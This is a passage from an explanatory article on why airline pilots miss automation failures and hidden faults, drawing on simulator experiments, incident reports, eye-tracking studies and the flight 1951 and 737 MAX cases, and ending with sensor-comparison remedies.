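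On 432 of the 702 approaches, the autopilot failed in either pitch or roll between 450 and 100 feet above the ground. A pilot who noticed had to call out the failure, disconnect the autopilot for that axis and fly the axis by hand. The experimenters varied the warning, and they counted a miss if the pilot didn't notice the failure within 30 seconds.

| Warning of an autopilot failure | Passive failures missed | Average response | Slow movements missed | Average response |
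|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 | 15.68 seconds | 2 of 72 | 7.15 seconds |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.34 seconds | 2 of 72 | 6.82 seconds |
| Caution light and a panel naming the failure | 2 of 72 | 8.43 seconds | 1 of 72 | 7.18 seconds |

Pilots missed 29% of passive failures with no warning and 3% when a panel named the failure. The overall miss rate of 18% (39 of 216) is a poor estimate for either condition. The caution light alone reduced the misses only from 21 to 16, and false alarms about passive failures rose from two to four. Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were partly guessing.

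The response times include calling out the failure and disconnecting the autopilot, so pilots noticed somewhat sooner than the times in the table. However, the averages seem to leave out the misses, because the times vary too little to include many of 30 seconds or more. Counting each of the 21 misses as 30 seconds would raise the average for passive failures without a warning from 15.68 seconds to about 20. Even in 15.68 seconds, the aircraft descended about 146 feet, which is a lot for an aircraft already below 450 feet.

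Every pilot flew the approaches without a warning before those with one, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the caution light and the full panel, because the experimenters alternated the order of those two between pilots.

The pilots did worst when they had to notice that something hadn't happened. On 54 approaches, the autopilot failed to start raising the nose at 50 feet, and the only sign was that a light did not come on. Pilots missed 37 of these failures (69%), though they had only about five seconds before touchdown. The crew of flight 1951 also had to notice that something hadn't happened, but they had 24 seconds.

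Vreuls and colleagues point out that these pilots must have realised very early that something would fail on every approach. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight has no such reason to look for failures, and may well miss more of them.

Even so, the results can replace the guessed miss rates in the earlier calculation about shared causes. The guesses were 50% without an alert and 1% with one, while the 1967 rates are 29% and about 3%. If one hazardous fault in ten also disables its alert, out of 1,000 faults crews would miss about 29 of the 100 without an alert and 25 of the 900 with one. The faults without an alert would still account for just over half of the misses.

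### Slow failures and false readings

How quickly pilots respond depends heavily on how obvious the failure is. Gawron summarises a 1997 experiment on general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots, with 290 to 10,000 hours of experience, in a simulator that didn't move.

| Failure | Fastest response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
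| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.09 seconds | 4.88 seconds |
| Runaway nose-down pitch | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Autopilot changes the pitch by 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Artificial horizon slowly drifts | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

The response after a third of a second was probably a coincidence, because the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree by then. After 73.7 seconds, it would have moved almost 15 degrees.

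One pilot took more than four minutes to notice the drifting horizon. This failure was the most like the thermostat with the bad sensor, because the reading was false. A pilot can discover such a fault only by comparing the reading with something else.

In a similar study the year before, Beringer reported response times of 11.8 to 53.8 seconds when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees per second. Those times must include more than the time pilots took to notice the fault, since at that rate an aircraft would roll through 323 degrees in 53.8 seconds. Studies differ in what they count as a response, so their results can be compared only roughly.

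Pilots also seem to pay less attention to some readings than to others. In Gai and Curry's 1977 experiment, which had only two participants, pilots noticed errors in the glide path indicator sooner than errors in the airspeed indicator.

### Watching the autopilot or flying by hand

An autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it, so pilots might notice faults sooner when flying by hand. The early experiments that Gawron reviews gave conflicting results on whether they do.

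Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots fly landings in a simulator with no outside view. The pilots noticed failures sooner when the autopilot was controlling the affected axis, and they missed failures only when they were controlling that axis by hand. In the 1967 experiment, pilots also became worse at noticing faults when they had to fly even one axis by hand.

Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people noticed changes in a system's behaviour faster and more accurately when they controlled it by hand than when they watched it run automatically. Their participants either followed a moving target on a screen with a joystick or watched an automatic system follow it. Practice with the joystick also made people better at detecting failures when they later only watched, but practice at watching didn't help people who later took control.

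A 1996 summary by Parasuraman and colleagues described participants who did two tasks by hand while also looking after an engine display. The participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task themselves and less than 40% when automation handled it. Pilots detected less than 60%.

These results may be compatible, because landing an aircraft by hand takes more attention than following a target with a joystick. Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps if it provides useful cues and the person isn't too busy to use them.

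More recently, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested masking directly. Twenty airline and commercial pilots flew a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propeller engines. Each pilot had two problems, once with the autopilot on and once while flying by hand:

- The left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control column to the right.
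- Ice built up and made the nose rise. The autopilot held it down by moving the column forward, until the column reached its limit after 92 seconds and the aircraft began to stall.

The researchers told the pilots that the aim was to judge how realistic the simulator was. They also mixed in four other flights, two of which had no failure, to make the problems harder to predict.

| Problem | Flown by | Average time to notice | Range |
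|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | 9 to 39 |
| Engine failure | Pilot | 20.8 seconds | 8 to 42 |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | 52 to 95 |
| Icing | Pilot | 69.8 seconds | 37 to 92 |

With the autopilot on, 8 of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall. When flying by hand, pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner on average. This was a smaller advantage than the researchers had expected, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Two pilots flying by hand still didn't notice the icing until the stall, and they seem to have corrected the pitch without being aware of it. People, like autopilots, can apparently mask a fault by compensating for it.

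The engine failure showed up on a gauge, unlike the icing. With the autopilot on, 13 pilots noticed the engine failure from the gauge and five from the falling airspeed. The gauge probably explains much of the difference in detection time between the engine failure (20 seconds) and the icing (78 seconds), though the two problems also developed at different speeds.

*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023), the thesis behind this study, also compared pilots who rested their hands on the column with those who didn't. In the icing flights on autopilot, the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed the problem after a median of 69 seconds, and two of them noticed only at the stall. The other seven took a median of 92 seconds, and six of them noticed only at the stall. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those holding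 the column may have been more attentive to begin with.

The times don't apply directly to airliners. Each pilot was alone in an unfamiliar light aircraft, and an airliner would have alerted its pilots to the engine failure and the approaching stall. The pilots were probably also more watchful than on a normal flight.

### Surprises on ordinary flights

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) used reports from airline pilots instead of a simulator. They searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary reports, for events in 2012 that involved automation. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described an automation surprise.

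In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. The aircraft departed from its planned climb or descent in 48 of these cases, went off course in 35, was at the wrong altitude in 33 and changed speed in 27. In another 21 cases, the crew noticed an unexpected control movement before it had much effect.

Pilots were the first to notice 78% of the surprises, but air traffic control was first to notice 63% of the course deviations (about 22 of the 35) and 24% of the altitude deviations. A likely reason is that a crew that has entered the wrong route sees the aircraft following it, while the controller compares the aircraft's track with the route it was supposed to take.

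Most of these surprises didn't begin with an equipment fault. Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases, and 66% of those involved a mistake by the pilots. About half of those mistakes happened while the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. The automation or another technical system was responsible in 24% of the 213 cases. The 64% figure therefore doesn't measure how often pilots miss broken automation.

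This rate also doesn't apply to automation surprises in general, because pilots decide which events to report. Surprises that nobody noticed go unreported, which makes crews look better at noticing them than they are. Crews can also look worse than they are, because pilots have little reason to report a surprise they noticed immediately. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, so a pilot who has just been told by a controller that the plane is off course has a good reason to file a report.

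These differences can greatly skew the reports. Suppose crews notice 900 surprises early and 100 late. If they report 2% of the early ones and 32% of the late ones, the database will contain 18 early cases and 32 late ones. The late cases will make up 64% of the reports but only 10% of the surprises. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the true share of late detections could be much lower than 64%, or higher if many surprises go unnoticed.

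Observers in the cockpit can record surprises that pilots wouldn't bother to report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the FAA, analysed such observations alongside accident and incident reports. Pilots may be more careful when someone is watching, but they don't choose which events the observer records.

### Where pilots look

Eye-tracking cameras can help show whether a pilot never looked at a cue or saw it but didn't understand it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of one such study, by a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that included Sarter and Wickens. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times, the researchers artificially changed a mode on the flight mode annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice. Near the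 end of the flight, they removed the glide path indication.

The team found that pilots monitored basic readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays that showed what the automation was set to do. Pilots often didn't check that a mode they had selected had come on, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

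A glance at the right display is therefore weak evidence that the pilot has understood it. Mumaw and Billman make this point in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. They add that people can also be aware of information they haven't looked at directly, so an eye-tracker may overestimate or underestimate how much a pilot knows.

In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis studied where both pilots looked at the same time during 375 periods of manoeuvring by Boeing 737 crews before they lined up with the runway. The pilot flying looked at the main attitude display, which includes the artificial horizon, for an average of 47.8 seconds when the autopilot was on and 212.8 seconds when it was off. The other pilot's average was also lower with the autopilot on, at 39.8 seconds compared with 58.5. Both pilots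 spent more time looking at the navigation display when the autopilot was on.

This makes the second pilot a weaker safeguard than it might seem. If two pilots each miss 30% of failures independently, only 9% of failures will be missed by both. If they neglect the same display at the same time, both could miss close to 30%.

Researchers still know little about what makes monitoring effective. Sarter's review of eye-tracking research for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024), found only limited data on how pilots divide their attention and how well this works. Existing guidance mostly describes the results pilots should achieve, not how to achieve them.

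### Noticing a failure and handling it well

A crew can notice a failure quickly and still respond badly. Perez Gago's 2025 MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, examined official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 to see whether crews had responded appropriately when a system on a large aircraft failed. It compared the results with those of a study covering 1990 to 2000.

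Crews handled hydraulic and electrical failures better than in the earlier study. They responded appropriately to a particularly low share of failures in instruments and navigation, fuel systems and automated flight systems. The rates for instruments and navigation and for automated flight systems had been low in the earlier study too.

Text messages from the aircraft's alerting system were associated with better responses to electrical and hydraulic failures, but made no substantial difference for the other three groups of failures. This is consistent with the 737 MAX accidents, in which none of the messages identified MCAS. It also suggests that a miss rate measured with a clear warning, like the 3% in 1967, may be too low for failures in complex systems.

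Crews of newer aircraft types responded appropriately more often, but this is only a correlation, and airlines may also have changed their training and procedures over the same period. The thesis covers only events that authorities investigated, so it leaves out many failures that crews handled without trouble.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers have tested some kinds of failure far more than others. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures partly to encourage more realistic experiments. Their classification has three categories for failures that come from the automation and a separate one for human and organisational mistakes.

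| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | The automation loses a function, for instance because its power or an instrument fails | An autopilot that stops responding |
| Systemic automation failures | Parts of the system interact badly, as when automation hides a failed component or works outside the conditions it was designed for | The fuel transfer that hid part of the leak on Air Transat flight 236 |
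| Human-automation interaction breakdowns | The design makes it hard for people to follow or direct the automation, as with a hidden mode | The unexpected landing mode on flight 1951 |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | Someone turns the automation off by mistake, or hasn't had enough training to use it | A crew who believe the autopilot is on when it isn't |

The categories overlap, so researchers who use the classification may count the same event differently. Flight 1951, for example, is also a systemic failure, because the autothrottle did what its designers intended but at a height where they never meant it to act.

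Kanaan and Donmez applied it to experiments on automated road vehicles. Of the studies they reviewed, 82 used interaction breakdowns, mainly unexpected or hidden modes, 22 used driver takeover situations that could result from an elementary failure, and only two used systemic failures. They suggest several reasons for this, including the cost of building realistic failures, convenience, and uncertainty about how new technology will fail. Some researchers may also not need varied failures to answer their questions.

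Their count covers driving, so it can't show how large the gap is in aviation. Neither flight experiment tested a shared-cause fault like the altimeter fault on flight 1951, so their results can't be used as miss rates for such faults. Vreuls and colleagues assumed a perfect warning system, so an autopilot failure could never also disable the warning light. In the Piper Seneca experiment, the autopilot masked the icing by compensating for it, but the displays received no false data.

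Skraaning and Jamieson have begun to address this with simulator experiments on how nuclear power plant operators respond to systemic failures. Such experiments also need to prevent participants from anticipating the failures. Participants in many laboratory studies experience a fixed number of failures at random times and soon learn to expect them. In practice, failures are rarer but often depend on conditions, such as ice or an unusual approach, that an experienced operator might learn to recognise.

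No experiment of a practical size could show that crews are reliable enough to be the last safeguard. To be 95% confident that crews meet Sherry and Mauro's limit of one miss in 10,000, researchers would have to test crews on about 30,000 failures, and the crews would have to notice every one. In 1967, pilots with the full warning panel missed two of 72 passive failures.

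## Why do trained pilots miss it?

The captain of flight 1951 and the pilots in the 1967 experiment were highly experienced, so inexperience is at most a small part of the answer. Researchers usually give other reasons: the early cues look normal, pilots check reliable automation less often, they wait for alerts, or they don't know how the automation works. Some evidence supports each reason, and several may apply to the same accident.

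### Cues that look normal

When the throttles closed on flight 1951, the crew wanted idle thrust, so they learned almost nothing from it about whether the autothrottle was working. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after new evidence, puts a number on this:

odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a fault, divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 has an autothrottle fault of this kind, and the fault always closes the throttles. Suppose a working autothrottle also closes them on 95% of approaches as steep as this one. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so seeing the throttles close raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.05 in 100,000.

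Stronger evidence came when the throttles stayed closed after the speed had fallen below the selected 144 knots, because a working autothrottle would normally have added thrust. If a working one would leave the throttles closed at that point on only 1 approach in 100, the likelihood ratio for this second piece of evidence is 100. The table shows the effect on two pilots who start with different beliefs. All of these probabilities are assumptions.

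| What the pilot has noticed so far | Pilot who starts at 1 in 100,000 | Pilot who starts at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001% | 10% |
| Throttles closed during a planned slow-down | 0.00105% | 10.5% |
| Throttles still closed with the speed too low | 0.1% | 92% |

The pilot in the right-hand column knows that the left altimeter is faulty and that the autothrottle uses it. The crew of flight 1951 knew about the altimeter, but nothing in their manuals or training connected it to the autothrottle. From the same cues, the better-informed pilot would be almost sure of a fault, while the other would still think a fault very unlikely.

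A pilot can correct a low speed without diagnosing the fault, though, because an aircraft that is too slow with its throttles closed needs more thrust whatever the reason. Ambiguity therefore explains why nobody reacted in the first 70 seconds or so, when the aircraft was doing what the crew wanted, but not why nobody reacted after that.

For the rest of the time, the crew had to notice that an expected change wasn't happening. Dekker cites studies which found that people monitoring changing processes are much worse at noticing a lack of change than a change. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this difficulty, because it describes what someone should conclude from evidence they have already noticed.

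### Checking less often

Complacency, in the technical sense, means checking automation less when it has so far been reliable. In the classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when the reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

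This second result shows that the participants could see the failures. They missed them when other tasks competed for their attention, and missed more when the automation's steady performance gave them little reason to keep checking. Airline automation is closer to this steady kind and much more reliable than a laboratory system that fails several times a session, so pilots may check it even less, though this is an extrapolation.

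The word "complacency" also suggests that people checked less than they should have, which the comparison between the two kinds of automation doesn't establish. Someone with several tasks has to divide their time among them, and it is reasonable to spend less of it on a system that rarely fails. To call this a mistake, researchers would need to work out how much checking was best and show that people did less.

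Even so, a small change in checking can matter a lot when time is short. If a pilot looks at the speed at random moments, on average every *m* seconds, the chance of not looking during a period of *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/*m*). On flight 1951, the speed was below its target for 24 seconds before the stick shaker activated, and the box around the speed reading flashed amber for the last nine.

| Average gap between looks | No look in 24 seconds | No look in the last 9 seconds |
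|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9% | 41% |
| 20 seconds | 30% | 64% |
| 40 seconds | 55% | 80% |

Real pilots don't look at random, and a flashing box may attract an extra glance. But in the table, a pilot who drifts from checking every 10 seconds to every 40 becomes about six times as likely to go the whole 24 seconds without looking. The habit is hard to correct because nothing bad comes of it on the thousands of flights where the autothrottle works.

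### Waiting for an alert

Pilots may also stop looking for problems because they expect the automation to alert them. Researchers call it automation bias when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. This bias can lead to omission errors, where a person misses an event because the automation didn't alert them to it, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice from the automation.

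Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid, and their response rate was much lower than that of the volunteers who relied on the flight instruments alone.

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in the International Journal of Aviation Psychology, found that professional pilots made errors similar to the students', so being new to flying may not explain why the students trusted the aid. The researchers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found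 this only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more.

They also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. In an interview after an incident, a pilot who sincerely reports having seen a normal reading may be recalling what they expected to see.

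Relying on alerts is especially risky with a shared-cause fault, and the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how many more faults crews might miss as a result. Of 1,000 hazardous faults, 100 came without an alert, and crews missed 29 of those and 25 of the other 900, or 54 in total. If relying on alerts made crews miss 50 of the 100 instead of 29, the total would rise to 75. With no alerts at all, crews would miss 290 if they missed 29% of all the faults. Under these assumptions, alerts are well worth having even if pilots come to depend on them.

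This explanation fits the *Royal Majesty* better than flight 1951. The ship's officers had learned from brief GPS faults to expect an alarm, but the 737 had no audible low-speed alert before the stick shaker activated, so its crew had less reason to expect a warning in time.

### Not knowing how the automation works

A pilot has to know what automation should be doing to notice that it is doing the wrong thing. Mauro and colleagues tested this knowledge by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had behaved unexpectedly, and got enough usable data from 178. Every pilot explained the takeoff event, and half explained each of the others.

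| What the aircraft did | Why | All explanations correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshot the line to the runway after a sharp turn | It met the line at too great an angle to turn in time | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| Climbed straight ahead when told to turn after takeoff | The automation doesn't allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Ignored a new altitude and kept climbing | The automation was already capturing the old altitude | 49.4% | 58.4% |
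| Didn't follow the route to a newly entered runway | The change had left a gap in the programmed route | 29.2% | 41.6% |
| Missed the height limits on a programmed descent | The result depended on calculations that pilots can't see | 21.3% | 39.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these appear to be numbers of pilots. Nineteen of 89 pilots correctly explained the programmed descent, and 86 of 178 correctly explained the takeoff.

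Pilots did best on the event that could happen the same way in manual flight. They did worst on the two that involved the flight computer's stored route and hidden calculations. Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand the automation less well as it becomes more complex. This is plausible, but they compared only five events, which also differ in other ways.

Pilots' performance was unrelated to their rank, flight hours, experience with automation, or where they had learned about it, even though the captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation, so many of those who gave wrong explanations probably didn't realise how much they didn't know.

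The questionnaire tested what pilots knew, not whether they would notice a fault. Pilots were told that something unexpected had happened, which is the hardest thing to find out in a cockpit. But they had no displays to consult, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. The researchers didn't test whether pilots who explained the events well would notice a real fault sooner.

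Pilots decide where to look partly based on what they expect. Dekker cites 2001 eye-tracking results from Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, in which pilots didn't look at the flight mode annunciator during 45% of the automatic mode changes they expected and 62% of those they didn't. A pilot with a faulty mental model expects fewer of the changes that matter, and so may be less likely to see them.

Knowledge also affects how much pilots can learn from a cue they have seen. A pilot who knew that the annunciator on flight 1951 should have shown "MCP SPD" could have taken "RETARD" as near proof that something was wrong. To a pilot who thought "RETARD" only meant closed throttles, it matched what the crew wanted, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Dekker adds that someone has to read a written label and remember what it means, and that the label gives the automation's current state without showing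 what will happen next.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose track of automation they rely on, handing over more of a task should make failures harder to deal with. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They predict that a higher degree of automation will improve performance and reduce work when everything functions, but worsen performance when the automation fails. They also predict that it will lower situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on.

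Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 by combining the results of 18 studies. But few studies at the time had tested professional operators in realistic settings, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

That paper was a reply to Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), who, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported testing licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked with four degrees of automation in a system that helped them carry out operating procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in more detail:

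1. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 small valves. One failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open.
2. A disturbance, such as a leak, made the relief system operate again. The crew needed to close a backup valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, the relief system operated once more, and the crew had to close the backup valve again.

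Crews didn't handle the failure significantly worse with more automation. Their situation awareness actually improved (p = 0.01), the opposite of the prediction.

Wickens and colleagues raised several objections. The valve had failed, not the automated procedure system. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. The operators reported more trouble staying involved when the automation did more. And to measure awareness, the experimenters asked the operators which plant readings were important, not what those readings were.

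Skraaning and Jamieson have a good answer to the objection about numbers. They added data from two more scenarios, which they calculate gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). That chance depends on the size of the effect, so they could still have missed a small one.

They also have a good answer about the valve. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), their paper on what should count as an automation failure, argues that overly narrow definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. On flight 1951, the autothrottle worked as designed, but a sensor outside it failed. If experiments had to exclude such cases, we would learn little from them about the accidents that matter most here.

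Their defence of the awareness measure is weaker. They say that stopping a realistic simulation to question the crew would have been intrusive, and that questions at the end were acceptable because experienced operators keep an updated memory of events. That may be true, but a pilot can know that airspeed is important without knowing that it has dropped to 109 knots.

Endsley, a human factors researcher, renewed the criticism in 2024. She criticised the sample and the awareness measure, and objected that the experimenters hadn't tested whether scenario order affected the results and that the crews had no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order and that crews had to deal with several developing problems at once. They added that crews hadn't simply learned the solution the first time, since crews varied in whether they found it, when they applied it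 and how long they took to do so.

The reply about competing tasks is convincing. Randomising the order stops it from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but with only eight crews, chance imbalances could remain. Randomising also can't make the later failures surprising, because a crew that has already met a stuck relief valve has reason to look for another.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment doesn't show whether more automation makes it harder to notice a fault that hides its own cues. The first 30 minutes were meant to give the crew a chance to observe the stuck valve, and the automated procedure couldn't continue past it, so the crews could have known about the failure before they had to handle it. The results are still evidence against a general rule that more automation makes every failure harder to handle.

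### Were the cues there to be seen?

A sceptic might say that this excuses the crew. On flight 1951, the speed scale and artificial horizon were correct, three pilots were in the cockpit, and watching the speed on approach is one of a pilot's most basic jobs. The Dutch Safety Board found that they failed to monitor speed and pitch. A natural explanation would be that they had become complacent and stopped checking the speed because the autothrottle normally held it.

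Dekker objects that this confuses *available* data with *observable* data. Data are available if investigators can show that they were physically present in the cockpit, and observable if the crew could have noticed them given the displays, their other tasks and what they knew at the time. After an accident, everyone knows which few readings mattered and can easily forget that the crew saw them among many others.

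Dekker gives specific reasons why the speed may have been hard to see. The landing checklist was on a large laminated card, and going through it properly takes more than a minute. When Dekker tried holding the card in a 737 cockpit, one of the most natural places for the captain to hold it was in front of the control wheel, where it blocked the view of the main display, including the speed. The runway lights were also probably coming into view, which would have drawn the captain's eyes outside. But nobody knows how the captain held the card, and Dekker accepts that nothing seems to have blocked the first officer's view.

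Dekker also argues that the crew's behaviour was ordinary. In a 2006 study he cites, Björklund and colleagues tracked both pilots' eyes on 12 flights with 512 mode changes. Crews never looked at the annunciator for about 40% of the changes, and they followed the airline's full procedure for checking and announcing a change only 29 times. In a 2007 study he co-wrote, crews under high workload left out 53% of the announcements. He says that many crews continue below 1,000 feet with an unfinished checklist, finish it on the way down, and nearly always land safely.

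Skipping a check that most crews skip can be part of the cause of a crash, because every crew that skips it is exposed when the rare fault occurs. But it can't explain why this crew crashed and others didn't. The eye-tracking figures are about mode changes, so they are a better excuse for missing the word "RETARD" than for missing the speed, which pilots look at much more often.

The Damascus approach the day before is better evidence about the speed. A different crew also let the speed fall well below its target. One flight can't show how most crews would do, but this one makes it harder to blame the accident on something unusual about the crew of flight 1951.

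Both sides risk arguing in a circle. If researchers infer complacency from a missed cue, they can't use complacency to explain why the crew missed it. And if a cue counts as unobservable whenever a crew misses it, no accident could count against Dekker's account. Each side needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the crew missed the cue.

Experiments support both explanations. The pilots in the 1967 experiment were probably expecting failures and so had little reason to be complacent, yet they missed 29% of passive failures when they had no warning, compared with 3% when they had the full panel. This supports Dekker's view that some failures are hard to notice even for people who are looking. The 1993 experiment supports the complacency explanation, because the difference between constant and varying reliability disappeared when people had nothing else to do.

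The dispute is partly about where to look for an explanation. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts two approaches. One compares individuals with a standard of good performance, and the other asks how people made sense of their situation, given the culture, equipment and colleagues around them. Mumaw also looks beyond the individual pilot and emphasizes cockpit displays that leave crews with an incomplete picture of what the automation is doing. Someone can accept all this and still think that a crew should have checked its speed, but saying that the crew "failed to monitor" describes what happened without explaining why.

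### Telling the explanations apart

A pilot who misses a cue may never have looked at it, may have looked without recognising the problem, or may have recognised a conflict and trusted the automation anyway. Researchers often call both the first and the last of these automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates them into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, people follow the automation without consulting easily found evidence against it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the automation regardless. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form resembles complacency and may involve negligence, while the strong form involves handing over too much of one's own judgement.

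The three possibilities lead to different predictions about what an experiment would find:

| Why the pilot missed the cue | Eye-tracking | Effect of earlier automation failures | Effect of a clearer label in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked | No glance at the cue | Fewer misses | Little change |
| Looked but didn't recognise the problem | A glance, then no reaction | Little change | Fewer misses |
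| Recognised the conflict but trusted the automation | A glance, perhaps followed by checks elsewhere | Fewer misses | Little change |

An experiment could vary both the autothrottle's past reliability and the clarity of its mode label. Some pilots would first fly many approaches with an autothrottle that always worked, and others with one that occasionally failed. Within each group, half would see an ambiguous label like "RETARD" and half a label that named the landing mode. Each pilot would then face a single unexpected failure while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers would have to stop the simulator soon afterwards, ask what the pilot had noticed, and compare the answer with the recording, because the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment remembered cues that weren't there.

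The main obstacle is the number of pilots needed. A failure can surprise each pilot only once, so each pilot provides one result. If a clearer label reduced the miss rate from 50% to 30%, a large improvement, researchers would need about 93 pilots with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance. That is 186 pilots in total, compared with 20 in the Piper Seneca experiment.

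## Which changes make hidden faults visible?

Engineers can make a fault easier to notice without first settling why crews miss it. They can compare sensors, add alerts or redesign displays, and airlines can change their training. Against a shared-cause fault, a remedy helps only if it still works while the fault is present. For example, a separate thermometer across the room would reveal the drifting thermostat's error, but a second display wired to the thermostat's sensor would show the same wrong temperature.

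### Comparing sensors

On flight 1951, the right-hand altimeter could have exposed the fault. It was reading correctly, but the autothrottle didn't use it. Newer 737 software was supposed to block the landing mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. If the left altimeter reads −8 feet, the difference is the aircraft's true height plus 8 feet. That stays above 20 feet until the aircraft descends to 12 feet, where the throttles should be closing anyway.

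Many older aircraft went without such protection for years. The FAA (2014) ordered airlines to install new or reworked autothrottle computers in 497 US-registered 737s, so that one wrong altimeter reading could not close the throttles early. AVweb's *FAA Proposes 737 Autothrottle AD*, citing The Wall Street Journal, linked the order to the crash of flight 1951. The FAA estimated that the labour would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, not counting the computer. Airlines had until September 2017 to comply, more than eight years after the crash.

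Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three, a computer can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, a review for NASA, warn that this method can still produce the wrong answer. They suggest making doubtful readings look different on the display and showing the crew when sensors disagree.

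Voting also depends on the sensors failing independently. On flight 447, a fourth airspeed probe of the same kind would have flown through the same ice as the other three. Comparing a reading with a value measured or calculated another way is safer. According to the NASA review, the Boeing 787 compares its airspeed readings with a synthetic airspeed, and its message states explicitly that the airspeed is unreliable. Earlier Boeing models had less direct messages, which could get lost among messages about the fault's side effects.

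The 787 has had problems too, though. Aviacionline's *FAA Issues Airworthiness Directive for Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2024) describes an order covering autothrottle errors during abandoned landings, possible radio altimeter inaccuracies, and possible weaknesses in low-speed protection and alerting.

### What the 737 MAX changes fix

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once. On Lion Air 610 and flight 302, the two sensors' readings were so far apart that even a loose comparison should have kept MCAS from acting.

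But the comparison does nothing about the false alarms. A crew could still face the stick shaker and the speed and altitude disagreements with MCAS out of the way. Boeing has developed a second change to deal with these. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each sensor behaves as the physics of flight says it should. Three of the checks are:

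- As the nose lifts at takeoff, the sensor should swing briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has built up enough speed, the sensor should read near zero.
- A sensor that jumps to a very high value and loses its heating current has probably hit a bird.

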